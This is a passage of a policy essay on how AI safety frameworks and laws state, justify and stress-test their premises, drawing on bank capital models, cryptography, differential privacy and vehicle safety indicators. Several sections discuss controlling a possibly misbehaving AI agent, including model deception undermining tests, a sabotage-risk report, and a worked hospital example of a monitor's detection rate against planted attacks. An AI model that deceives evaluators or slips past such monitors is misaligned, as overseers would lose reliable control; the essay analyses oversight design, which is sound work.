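Even the top score for assumptions, Google DeepMind's 50%, looks generous. The company acknowledged that measures against a misbehaving model depend on assumptions, for example about the model's propensities, but did not set them out for any particular measure. Meta got 25% for recognizing that deception by a model could make test results unreliable. Several companies did much better at explaining how their tests match what attackers could do. They may have had more practice with that premise, since they already run such tests, while measures against a misbehaving model are still largely research.

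The scores are limited because the researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with careful internal documents could score badly. They checked whether commitments were present but did not judge their quality. They also work or worked at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework. The criterion on assumptions makes up only 0.75% of the overall score, so ignoring it would barely change a company's ranking. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%.

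The frameworks contain many premises that are not labeled as such. OpenAI counted harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be far below that level but well above the threshold in the state laws. None of the twelve companies had a proper process for discovering kinds of risk that were not already on its list, and all scored 10% or less for this. They therefore assumed, mostly without argument, that their lists were complete.

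Some premises concern competitors. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival developed equally dangerous capabilities without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI had a similar clause. This reasoning may be right for one company's decision, but if several companies adopt it, each can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards while the total risk grows. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

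Companies can also change a threshold after they know the test results. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer included the thresholds. The timing does not prove that the test results caused the change. California now requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, which would make such a change easier to notice. New York will require the same from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and moved away from promising to pause development unilaterally, so its scores apply to an older version.

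A report on a particular model can show more of the reasoning than a general framework can. In October 2025, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its own policy would have had no reason to raise those doubts.

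The table compares the rules on the four questions.

| | Must developers state premises? | Must they justify them? | Do outsiders test them? | Who sees them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes, for design choices and data | Partly, with reasons for design choices | Only for some systems | Authorities on request |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, for expected uses and for what would undermine the argument | Yes, including safety margins | Usually, by testing the model | AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
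| California SB 53 | Not expressly | No, but false claims must be reasonable and in good faith | Not required | The public, if the framework or summaries include them |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not expressly, though the state could add reporting rules | As in California | Not required | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Not expressly | As in California | Annual audit, mainly of compliance | Auditor in full; the public and officials with redactions |

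## Requiring developers to justify and stress-test premises

Existing AI laws set no clear standard for how well a developer must justify a premise, and they seldom require anyone to try to disprove it. Banking regulators have been stricter. From 2007, large banks in Germany needed supervisors' approval for the models they used to estimate their own risks, but the estimates were still too low.

### Banks' estimates of their own risk

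A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks try to use as little as they can. Basel II, an international agreement, let large banks calculate how much capital each loan required based partly on their own estimate of how likely the borrower was to default within a year.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses German loan records up to 2012 to measure how banks' estimates of default risk differed when those estimates affected capital requirements. Banks switched to model-based requirements one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model first. A firm could therefore have loans from two banks in the same year, one whose estimate of the firm's default risk affected its capital requirement and one whose estimate didn't.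 For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower, which was enough to cut the requirements by 12.5–17.5%.

The banks don't seem to have believed these numbers, since they charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates. Banks short of capital also tended to report lower risks than other banks did for the same firm. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital requirement for all loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

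When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate did not change significantly, so a supervisor looking for altered figures might have found none. The bias was worse in loans made after the reform, and in portfolios where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves. Behn and colleagues think the models measured risk less well once capital depended on them. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors had a lot to check.

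### The Basel output floor

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Reforms to the Basel III Capital Framework* (2018) explains that the Basel Committee, which writes international bank capital rules, found that banks with similar businesses calculated very different levels of risk for their assets. In 2017 the committee agreed on an "output floor" to limit how much a bank can gain from using its own models.

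Under the formula set out by the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, first with the models it has permission to use and then with the regulator's standard formulas. Risk-weighted assets count each loan in proportion to its risk. The bank must use the higher of the first total and 72.5% of the second. If the models give €60 billion and the standard formulas give €100 billion, the bank must hold capital against €72.5 billion.

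The floor limits the bias but doesn't remove it. A bank whose honest estimate is €95 billion could report €80 billion without triggering the floor. The floor can also force a bank with unusually safe loans to hold capital against risks it doesn't have.

Governments still disagree about the output floor. In March 2026, US regulators proposed replacing the approaches that rely on banks' internal models (Orrick, 2026). Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* says the proposal would end internal models for credit and operational risk but also rejects the output floor for market risk. By December, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In its *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness* of the banking sector, the European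 Commission describes the floor as a backstop against modeled requirements that are too low, but promises to assess its impact.

### Sponsored cost-effectiveness studies

Health services often decide whether to pay for a drug by modeling its cost per extra year of healthy life. These models need premises that a clinical trial can't settle, such as how long the benefit lasts after the trial ends. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (2022), published in the BMJ, compared 8,192 of these analyses from 1976 to 2021, about 30% of which were sponsored by industry.

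Sponsored analyses were more likely than independent ones to find a cost below $50,000, with an adjusted odds ratio of 2.06. At that ratio, if half of the independent analyses found a cost below $50,000, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would too. The odds ratio was 2.95 for a $100,000 threshold and 3.34 for $150,000.

This is weaker evidence than the bank study, because the sponsored and independent analyses did not cover the same drugs. Companies may simply sponsor studies of products they expect to do well. BMJ's *Systematic bias found in cost-effectiveness studies sponsored by industry* summarizes an editorial by Adam Raymakers and Aaron Kesselheim that recommended open-source models and more money for independent analyses. Both would help whether the cause is biased modeling or selective sponsorship.

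### How far this carries over to AI

An AI company has the same kind of incentive as the banks, since a lower risk estimate lets it release a model sooner or with cheaper safeguards, but its bias may differ in size. Banks' estimates were biased even though they could be checked against defaults every year. Estimates of catastrophic misuse can't be checked this way, which could make the bias larger. It could also be smaller, because a bank with a low estimate was mainly saving money, while an AI company that underestimates the risk could cause a disaster that ruins it, and some of its own staff may object. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so a regulator should expect AI developers' premises to lean in their favor but shouldn't correct for this with a percentage taken from banking.

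One of the bank study's methods could work for AI. Interest rates were a better guide to defaults than the estimates banks gave supervisors, because banks lost money if they charged too little. AI companies also make forecasts for purposes other than regulation. Suppose a company assumes in its risk report that its model won't get much better at hacking for a year, while promising customers in its sales plan that the model will be far better at coding by spring. The regulator could ask for both forecasts and have the company explain the difference.

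### Asking for better reasons

Regulators could require evidence for each premise in proportion to how much depends on it. The V&V 40 standard for medical simulations already works this way. An AI developer might have forty premises and good evidence for only ten, so it matters which ten. A rough measure of a premise's importance is the chance that it is false times the chance of harm if it is. A premise with a 1% chance of being false and a 0.1% chance of harm if false adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk. A premise with a 0.1% chance of being false and a 50% chance of harm if false adds 1 in 2,000, so it deserves much more attention.

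A developer asked to estimate how likely each premise is to be false, and how much damage would follow, could understate either. Boeing's trouble with MCAS began when it classed a failure as less serious than it was. An assessor can avoid part of this problem by assuming that each premise is false and working out the consequences. The assessor can then rank the premises by the damage they could do, and consider likelihood later.

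Clinical trials are a precedent for requiring developers to fix their premises before the results are known. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 on large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only two of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register that measure in advance. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

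An AI company could similarly file its thresholds, test tasks and assumed number of attempts before it tests a model. Sometimes it will have a good reason to change them, such as discovering that a software bug makes half the tasks impossible. A ban on changes would then force the company to use a bad test. A better rule would let the company change a premise if it dates the change and reports the result under both versions.

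**Reasons for rejecting alternatives.** DO-333 requires aircraft developers to justify the assumptions they use, but not to list the ones they tried and dropped. US environmental law offers a model, since it requires federal agencies to consider a reasonable range of alternatives before approving a major project. Under a similar rule, a developer that calculated a risk in five defensible ways would report all five results, not just the most favorable one.

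A developer can defeat this requirement by listing alternatives that nobody would choose, a common complaint about environmental reviews. It can also stop calculating once it gets a number it likes. The assessor therefore needs the power to name an alternative and make the developer calculate the result.

### Four ways to stress a premise

Sensitivity analysis means recalculating a result with different premises to see how much the conclusion changes. Developers often vary a number by 10% either way and report that little changed. It is more useful to keep changing the number until the safety claim fails. UK banks already do something similar in "reverse stress tests", which start with the bank's failure and work back to what could cause it. Applied to a safety proof, this method gives a breaking point, such as "the argument fails if the monitor catches less than 98% of attacks". An assessor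 can compare that with the evidence without agreeing on a best estimate. Testing premises one at a time can miss cases where two premises each stay short of their breaking points but together make the argument fail.

An assessor can also choose its own values and rerun the developer's model with them. The Federal Reserve goes further and uses its own models to estimate what large banks would lose in a severe recession. In September 2026, it finalized changes to make this test more transparent (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will seek comment on its models and scenarios every year and average the results over two years. Transparency lets banks find the regulator's mistakes, but it also lets them arrange their business to do well on that particular test, much as a developer could tune an insulin controller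 to a known set of simulated patients. For AI, a regulator could publish the structure of its model and choose some of the values only after the developer has submitted its case.

The regulator could also set a default value that applies unless the developer has strong evidence for a better one. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long done this for chemicals. It often takes a dose that did no harm to animals and divides it by 100, using a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals and another because some people are more sensitive than others. A company with good data can argue for a smaller factor. An AI regulator might assume that a safeguard catches nothing if no outsider has tested it. Defaults become outdated, though, and one that is too lenient will weaken the standard for every developer at once, while one that is too harsh will make good safeguards look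 worthless.

The last option is to pay people to refute a premise, as ARIA does in its cybersecurity program. A failed attempt is weak evidence for the premise unless they tried hard, and a company that hires its own attackers can choose people who won't. Cryptographers have the most experience with this kind of testing, because they publish their premises and expect strangers to attack them.

### What happened to a premise about lattices

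ML-KEM is an encryption standard that should resist future quantum computers. Browsers and messaging apps already use it. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In its basic form, an attacker knows a table of numbers A and a list b, where

b = As + e (mod q).

The attacker has to find the secret s. This would be ordinary algebra without the small random errors e, which appear to make it extremely hard.

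ML-KEM builds the matrix A from blocks with a repeating algebraic structure, which makes the system faster and its keys smaller. Its designers wrote that the best known attacks did not use this structure, so they analyzed the problem as if the structure weren't there. This premise was convenient because it supported the more efficient design, but they stated it openly, and anyone could try to refute it.

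In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* pointed to a February 2026 paper that uses the structure of lattice systems to save a few bits of work, where each bit saved halves the work of an attack. The blog's author, Daniel Bernstein, is a party to the dispute, since he campaigns for always combining lattice systems with older encryption. He also objected to the claim that no attack of a certain type is known, because its qualifications excluded the attacks that do exist. An AI regulator should watch for similar qualifications, such as a claim that no jailbreak has worked "on the current version in a single conversation".

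On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results from one of its models, including a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, appeared the same day because Anthropic had shared the work with several of them two weeks earlier. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, the attack takes about n^(O(log n)) steps. In the simplest formula of this type, n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. With the exponential growth that cryptographers had hoped for, it would rise to 2¹²⁸.

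The real attack takes far more computation than this formula implies. CIRG estimates that it needs much more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-KEM, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. ML-KEM also gets its higher security levels by adding blocks, with n fixed at 256, so the new result doesn't directly describe how its security grows. The general premise that structure gives an attacker no advantage is false for very large blocks, but ML-KEM remains unbroken.

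People disagreed somewhat about what to do next. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised users to do nothing for now, because a hasty change could introduce mistakes. CIRG expected the attack to improve soon and recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, making systems easy to replace, and standardizing alternatives built on different mathematics. On December 3, NIST (2026), the US agency that issued the standards, said it remained confident in them. It urged organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster and called for existing projections to be re-evaluated.

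Years without a successful attack can be weak evidence of security when attackers get better tools. HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, had been open to attempted attacks since 2022 and passed two rounds of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a much better attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and Claude took about 60 hours to develop and verify it. Qtonic Quantum reports that HAWK's designers, who had known about the attack since June, withdrew the system within 17 hours of the announcement.

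Public attacks also produce false alarms. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes an apparent breakthrough that three other researchers refuted in August by proving that the algorithm could not work. Other discoveries stay secret. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) explains that the US National Security Agency was referring to weaknesses separate from the lattice papers when it called for a faster transition that December. Outsiders can't yet check those weaknesses.

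Some premises about AI would suit this treatment. If a company claims that its safeguards block 99% of harmful requests, an attacker with access can produce counterexamples that anyone can verify. Nobody can do that for an estimate of how many novices will spend six months on an attack. Publishing the details of a safeguard against bioweapons could also help people who want to make them, so a regulator might have to pay vetted attackers instead of inviting everyone. It should then ask for the record that CIRG wants from AI labs, showing what the attackers tried, what withstood their attacks and how much effort they made.

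### A monitor that catches 99% of attacks

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent maintain the software of several hospitals. A second AI model monitors the agent and blocks harmful actions. The company assumes that the agent will attempt at most 200 harmful actions a year, that the monitor will miss 1% of them, and that 5% of those it misses will cause a serious incident. The expected number of serious incidents is then

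200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1 a year.

The regulator's limit is 0.2. The table shows how the detection rate might appear in the company's premise list, which records each premise, the evidence for it, and what follows if the premise is false. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | The monitor blocks at least 99% of harmful actions |
| Evidence | It blocked 990 of 1,000 that the company's red team planted |
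| Fixed in advance | Yes, the company filed the test plan a month before the test |
| Alternative rejected | 97%, from an older test in which the agent had a tool that it no longer has |
| Range | 98.2% to 99.5% (95% confidence interval) |
| Breaking point | 98%, where expected incidents reach 0.2 a year |
| If the premise is false | Up to 10 serious incidents a year if the monitor catches nothing |

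The assessor should first examine why the company discarded the older test. At that test's figure of 97%, the company would expect 0.3 incidents a year and fail, so its case depends on having a good reason for discarding it. The reason is poor if the agent could do the same damage with its remaining tools.

The range also understates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for chance in the 1,000 trials, all of which the company's own staff wrote. Boeing's simulator test had a similar gap, since it left out the alarms that a real sensor failure would set off. The assessor therefore hires another team to write 200 new attacks, and the monitor blocks 188 of them, or 94%. Allowing for chance, its detection rate on attacks like these is unlikely to be above about 96.5%. At 94%, the company should expect 0.6 incidents a year, three times the limit.

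The number of attempts needs checking too. The expected number of incidents is 0.15, which is acceptable, with either 300 attempts and 99% detection or 200 attempts and 98.5% detection. With 300 attempts and 98.5% detection, it is 0.225, so the two changes together make the company fail, though neither would alone.

The regulator could reject the application, or it could approve it on the condition that a person authorizes every change to a live hospital system. If this cuts the chance that a missed attack causes a serious incident from 5% to 1%, the expected number of serious incidents falls to 0.12 a year, even with the 94% detection rate. The monitor's breaking point falls from a 98% detection rate to 90%. But the 1% is a new premise, and hospital staff who approve hundreds of changes a day may stop reading them. The regulator should ask for a test of this before relying on the figure.

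### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod review

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and to discount evidence that it isn't. She thought safety engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other ways of certifying a system.

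The Nimrod accident supports her. In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that led to the fire. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to provide independent advice, supported the work without reading the reports properly.

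Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to keep safety cases, but to rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand. The accident shows that a long document and an independent adviser can both fail if everyone involved already believes the conclusion. A single accident can't show how often safety cases fail, or whether another method would have caught this hazard.

Breaking points and paid attacks partly answer Leveson's objection, because they give someone the job of finding out how the argument fails. They won't help if the developer fills in the breaking points as a formality, or if the attackers share its belief that the system is safe. The premise list could then become mere paperwork, like the Nimrod safety case. An assessor might test for this by asking which premises the developer changed as a result of the exercise. A developer that listed forty premises and changed none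 probably didn't look very hard for flaws.

### False precision, few staff and small firms

Developers asked for numbers may supply figures that have no evidence behind them, like AECL's failure rate of 10⁻¹¹. A breaking point is less vulnerable to this problem. In the monitor example, the regulator needed to know only that detection was below 98%. But calculating that threshold still relied on the figures of 200 attempts and 5%, and the developer may have no good basis for either. If a developer can't defend even a range for a premise, the regulator should require a safeguard that doesn't depend on it.

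Regulators may also lack the people to do this work. The FAA had only a small office to oversee Boeing, and bank supervisors faced thousands of parameters at a single bank. Charging developers for reviews, as the FDA does for drugs and medical devices, would pay for more staff, but people who understand frontier AI are scarce and AI companies pay them well. A small regulator would do better to examine five important premises thoroughly than to skim forty. It could also check a few of the others at random, so that developers can't predict which ones will go unexamined.

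The burden on small firms is a fair concern, because a rule that rewards expensive evidence can put them at a disadvantage to big companies. Some pump manufacturers reported spending more than a person-year on a safety case. In Germany, only the largest banks could afford to build their own risk models, and Behn and colleagues found that these banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard approach.

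Defaults reduce this problem, since a start-up could accept the regulator's cautious value and skip the study. But it would be at a disadvantage if the default were much harsher than the values its larger competitors could get approved, as happened to the smaller banks. Limiting the strictest demands to the largest developers, as the new US state laws do, would help more.

### Limits set by the regulator

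In the monitor example, the regulator chose the limit of 0.2 incidents a year. In 2024, Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed this kind of arrangement, which they called "affirmative safety". Developers of high-risk AI would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Their evidence could include how the model behaves, how it works internally and how the company trained it, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

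Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, also in 2024, agreed that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, but considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to use directly for most release decisions. They proposed using a risk threshold, such as a maximum chance of a given number of deaths, to help set capability thresholds, such as a score on laboratory-planning tasks, and then basing release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

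A test score is much easier to check than a probability of catastrophe. But someone has to decide which score corresponds to an acceptable risk, and that decision depends on premises about who will use the model, how often they will try to cause harm, and what else they would need to succeed. If the developer decides, it can set a lenient threshold and pass without misreporting its results. The regulator would have to set the threshold itself or stress-test the developer's choice.

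Affirmative safety keeps the risk calculation visible, so outsiders can challenge the developer's premises each time. But it also gives developers more reason to skew those premises, since they can't change the risk limit itself. German banks skewed their risk estimates in their own favor even though regulators had written the formula that turned those estimates into capital requirements. A regulator that sets a risk limit should therefore introduce rules on premises at the same time.

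Without a fixed limit on risk, however, developers can easily escape even good rules on premises. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. The company with the hospital agent could have accepted the outside team's 94%, raised its limit from 0.2 incidents a year to 0.7, and released the agent without human approval.

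## Disclosing premises and checking them after approval

The assessor in the hospital example could challenge the monitor's 99% detection rate because the company had to give the assessor its premise list. Patients and outside researchers would normally see only the claim that the agent is safe, which can leave out important information. For example, the strength of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for statistics about people, depends on a number that the developer chooses and sometimes keeps secret.

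### One theorem, two values of ε

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. Someone who already knows the diagnosis of every patient but one could work out the last one by subtraction. To prevent this, the hospital adds random noise to the count. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, give the formal definition. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S,

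Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever else an attacker knows. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. If the attacker initially thinks the last patient has a 1% chance of having the disease, the published count can raise this to at most 1.1% when ε is 0.1, but to as much as 99.6% when ε is 10.

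The noise usually added to a count has an average size of 1/ε. When ε is 0.1, that is ten patients, which hides any individual. When ε is 10, it is a tenth of a patient, and rounding to the nearest whole number recovers the true count 99.3% of the time. The same proof covers both values, so the hospital could truthfully advertise "differential privacy" with either.

Near and Darais say that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, where protection depends on the details. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the US Census Bureau used 17.14 for its 2020 file on persons, and warns that developers could misuse the label "differentially private" when ε is large. But ε is a worst-case limit, so a system may reveal much less than its ε allows.

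The value of ε also means little without the unit of data it applies to. A film service might offer an ε of 0.1 for each film a customer watches. Privacy losses add up across films, so the limit for the whole viewing history of a customer who has watched 200 films is 20.

### How researchers found Apple's values

In June 2016, Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect data such as which emojis people type. It did not publish ε, although academics and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for details. Tang, Korolova and colleagues found the values in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). Apple added the noise on each user's computer before collecting the data, so the settings had to be on the computer too. The researchers decompiled the software on a Mac and read its configuration files. They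 also typed emojis and misspelled words to see what the software recorded, and changed the settings to learn what each one did.

Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, but the software allowed a total ε of up to 16 a day across four features, so the total could reach 480 after 30 days. Someone who rarely typed an emoji would lose much less privacy than this limit allowed, but the theorem guaranteed a heavy user almost no privacy. A reader who knew only the figure for each item would have thought the guarantee was far stronger than it was.

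This kind of investigation would rarely succeed with the premises of an AI safety case. Examining a company's chatbot would not reveal how many attacks the company expects each year, because that number exists only in the company's documents.

### A registry without a disclosure law

In 2016, Cynthia Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy, and two colleagues interviewed 11 people at the seven organizations they knew to be using it. One organization had a total ε of 0.1, which the interviewee called an arbitrary choice. Another was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year. Almost all had put useful results ahead of privacy when choosing ε.

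Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, proposed a public "Epsilon Registry". Organizations would have to disclose and justify the ε for each item of data, the unit it protects, how fast privacy losses add up and when they stop using the data. Dwork and colleagues doubted firms would do this voluntarily and called for a law to require it. The burden would be small, since a firm must already know its ε and publishing it doesn't weaken anyone's privacy.

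The registry went online in September 2025, but without the law. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) proposed that NIST host it as a voluntary resource. Entries come in three tiers of detail. The lowest omits ε, and only the highest includes the reasons for choosing it. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (Howarth, 2026) reports that the editors check whether entries are complete but do not judge the quality of the choices. Howarth, who works at NIST, expected the agency to launch its version in about August 2026, though Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* describes NIST's decision on hosting as still pending.

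Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, filled a prototype registry with 21 real uses of differential privacy and showed it to 16 practitioners. Several treated missing information as a sign of poor quality, despite being told that the registry's tiers measured only transparency. One said he would try to choose an ε among the strictest 5% or 10%, so disclosure might push some firms to do better. Others worried that firms would copy popular choices that were not good, or that regulators would use a firm's disclosures against it. Firms with a weak ε have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary registry, so the entries probably make the field look better than it is.

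NIST published the final version of SP 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating claims about differential privacy, in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). However, NIST says there is "no simple answer" to how much privacy to trade for useful results. In the draft, NIST had called the document a first step toward standards and certification, which would spare non-experts from interpreting ε themselves.

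### Who should see which premises

Publishing ε is safe because the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows it, but publishing many premises about AI could help attackers. If a company publishes the attacks that its monitor missed, other people can copy them. Even a number can help an attacker. In the earlier misuse example, getting past the safeguards takes about five months, and a determined novice who read this would know how long to keep trying.

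Secrecy also has drawbacks. Customers often have to keep a premise true, and they can't if they don't know about it. If the agent's approval depends on hospital staff reading every change, a hospital that doesn't know this might let staff approve changes in batches. Outsiders also can't refute a premise they can't see, and a company has more reason to call a weak premise a trade secret. A developer should therefore have to justify each redaction to the regulator instead of withholding the whole list.

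The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes a similar approach to data. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that, under the board's draft guidelines, whether data are anonymous for a particular recipient depends on what that recipient could find out. A premise can likewise be safe to show an assessor but risky to publish. Brännvall and colleagues also describe secure environments, where outsiders work with sensitive data under supervision and someone reviews whatever they want to take out. An assessor could study the attacks a company missed this way, as long as the regulator reviews what the assessor takes out. Otherwise the company could block criticism by calling it confidential.

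The table applies this to the hospital agent's premise list.

| Item | Public | Hospitals using the agent | Regulator and assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence | Summary | Summary and test conditions | All of it, including missed attacks |
| Fixed in advance? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the dated test plan |
| Alternatives rejected | Results | Results | Results, data and reasons |
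| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking point | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the calculation |
| If the premise is false | Summary | What could happen and how to respond | Full analysis |

The public would see most of the numbers by default, and the regulator could make exceptions for figures such as the five months.

### Safety performance indicators

A premise that was true at approval can become false later. UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles and other autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Koopman, who helped write the standard, distinguishes these from ordinary performance measures because each indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt or false, and the developer has to find out why and correct the problem, even if nobody was hurt.

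Suppose an automated car's safety proof assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The developer's cars can measure such braking in traffic, and a single reliable reading of 9 m/s² disproves the premise. The developer might then lengthen the following distance across its fleet until it has a new bound.

Checking a premise about a rate takes more data. If the safety case assumes that the cars fail to notice a pedestrian at most once in 100,000 km, the developer should expect no more than ten such failures in a million kilometers. But chance could produce 11 or 12, so the developer might set the threshold at 18. A fleet that just meets the assumed rate would reach that number only about 1.4% of the time. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait before anyone notices a real problem. As with test plans, the regulator should approve the threshold in advance.

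Crashes are the clearest sign that something is wrong, but they are rare and can hurt people before the developer learns of the problem. Developers therefore also want early indicators, such as driving too close to the car ahead. In October 2026, the European Commission presented an analysis of such indicators to the UN working group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of volunteer drivers that Olleja and colleagues also used.

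The Commission scored how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832. The score is the chance that the indicator rates a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect indicator would score 1.

Even an indicator with a score of 0.883 produces many false alarms. That score is consistent, for instance, with a threshold that flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, then among a million stretches the indicator would flag 80 of the 100 crashes and about 200,000 stretches in which nothing happened. A regulator could still use it to notice that a fleet was following other cars more closely than it did last month, but shouldn't treat each warning as a near miss.

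The drivers in SHRP2 were also human. An automated car might keep a safe distance from every vehicle it detects but crash into one it doesn't, and the distances recorded by its own sensors would show no problem before the impact. At least some indicators should therefore come from a separate source, such as roadside cameras or police crash reports. The Commission plans to test more datasets and collect field data, which could show whether the same indicators work for automated vehicles.

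### Checking the hospital agent's monitor

When a person authorizes every change, the hospital agent stays within its limit of 0.2 serious incidents a year as long as the monitor blocks at least 90% of harmful actions.

The company can't check this premise by counting the attacks that the monitor blocks, because the count leaves out the attacks that get through. If the monitor blocks 47 attacks in three months, the agent may have attempted 50, for a block rate of 94%, or 94, for a block rate of 50%.

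The company could instead plant 200 harmless test attacks a month and count the misses. It should expect 12 misses if the monitor blocks 94% of attacks, as the outside team measured, and 20 if it blocks 90%. Suppose 18 or more misses trigger an alarm. If the monitor still blocks 94%, the company will get a false alarm in about 6% of months. If the rate has fallen to 90%, the test will detect the drop about 72% of the time in the first month and about 92% of the time within two months.

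The required response could have two stages. As soon as the misses reach 18, the company would tell the regulator and run a larger test within a week. If that test confirms that detection is below 90%, the agent would lose access to live systems.

The result depends on the quality of the planted attacks. If the company reuses the same 200 every month, someone may end up training the monitor to recognize them. The assessor should write some of the attacks and replace them regularly. Brännvall and colleagues want researchers to validate each privacy test on cases where they know the answer, and to report the smallest problem it can detect. Both practices would also help when testing the monitor.

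### What nobody can observe in service

This kind of monitoring works for events that happen often or that a company can stage safely, but catastrophic misuse is rare and can't be staged safely. Suppose a developer claims that people will use its model to cause a catastrophe at most once in 1,000 years. Even if the true rate is once in 50 years, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. A decade of safe operation would therefore be poor evidence for the claim.

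Developers can watch for early signs, such as how many accounts they ban for asking about weapons, or how long hired testers take to get past the safeguards. But a drop in banned accounts could mean that fewer people are trying or that more are succeeding undetected. An attacker may also do most of the work away from the model, where the developer can't see it. If customers run the model on their own computers, the developer may see nothing.

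The European Commission could test its indicators against more than a thousand real crashes. There is no comparable record of catastrophes caused with the help of AI, so nobody can measure how well a rise in banned accounts would predict one. The premise list should mark premises that can't be tested this way as unobservable, so that the regulator knows to ask for stronger evidence or a backup safeguard before approval.

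### When a premise fails

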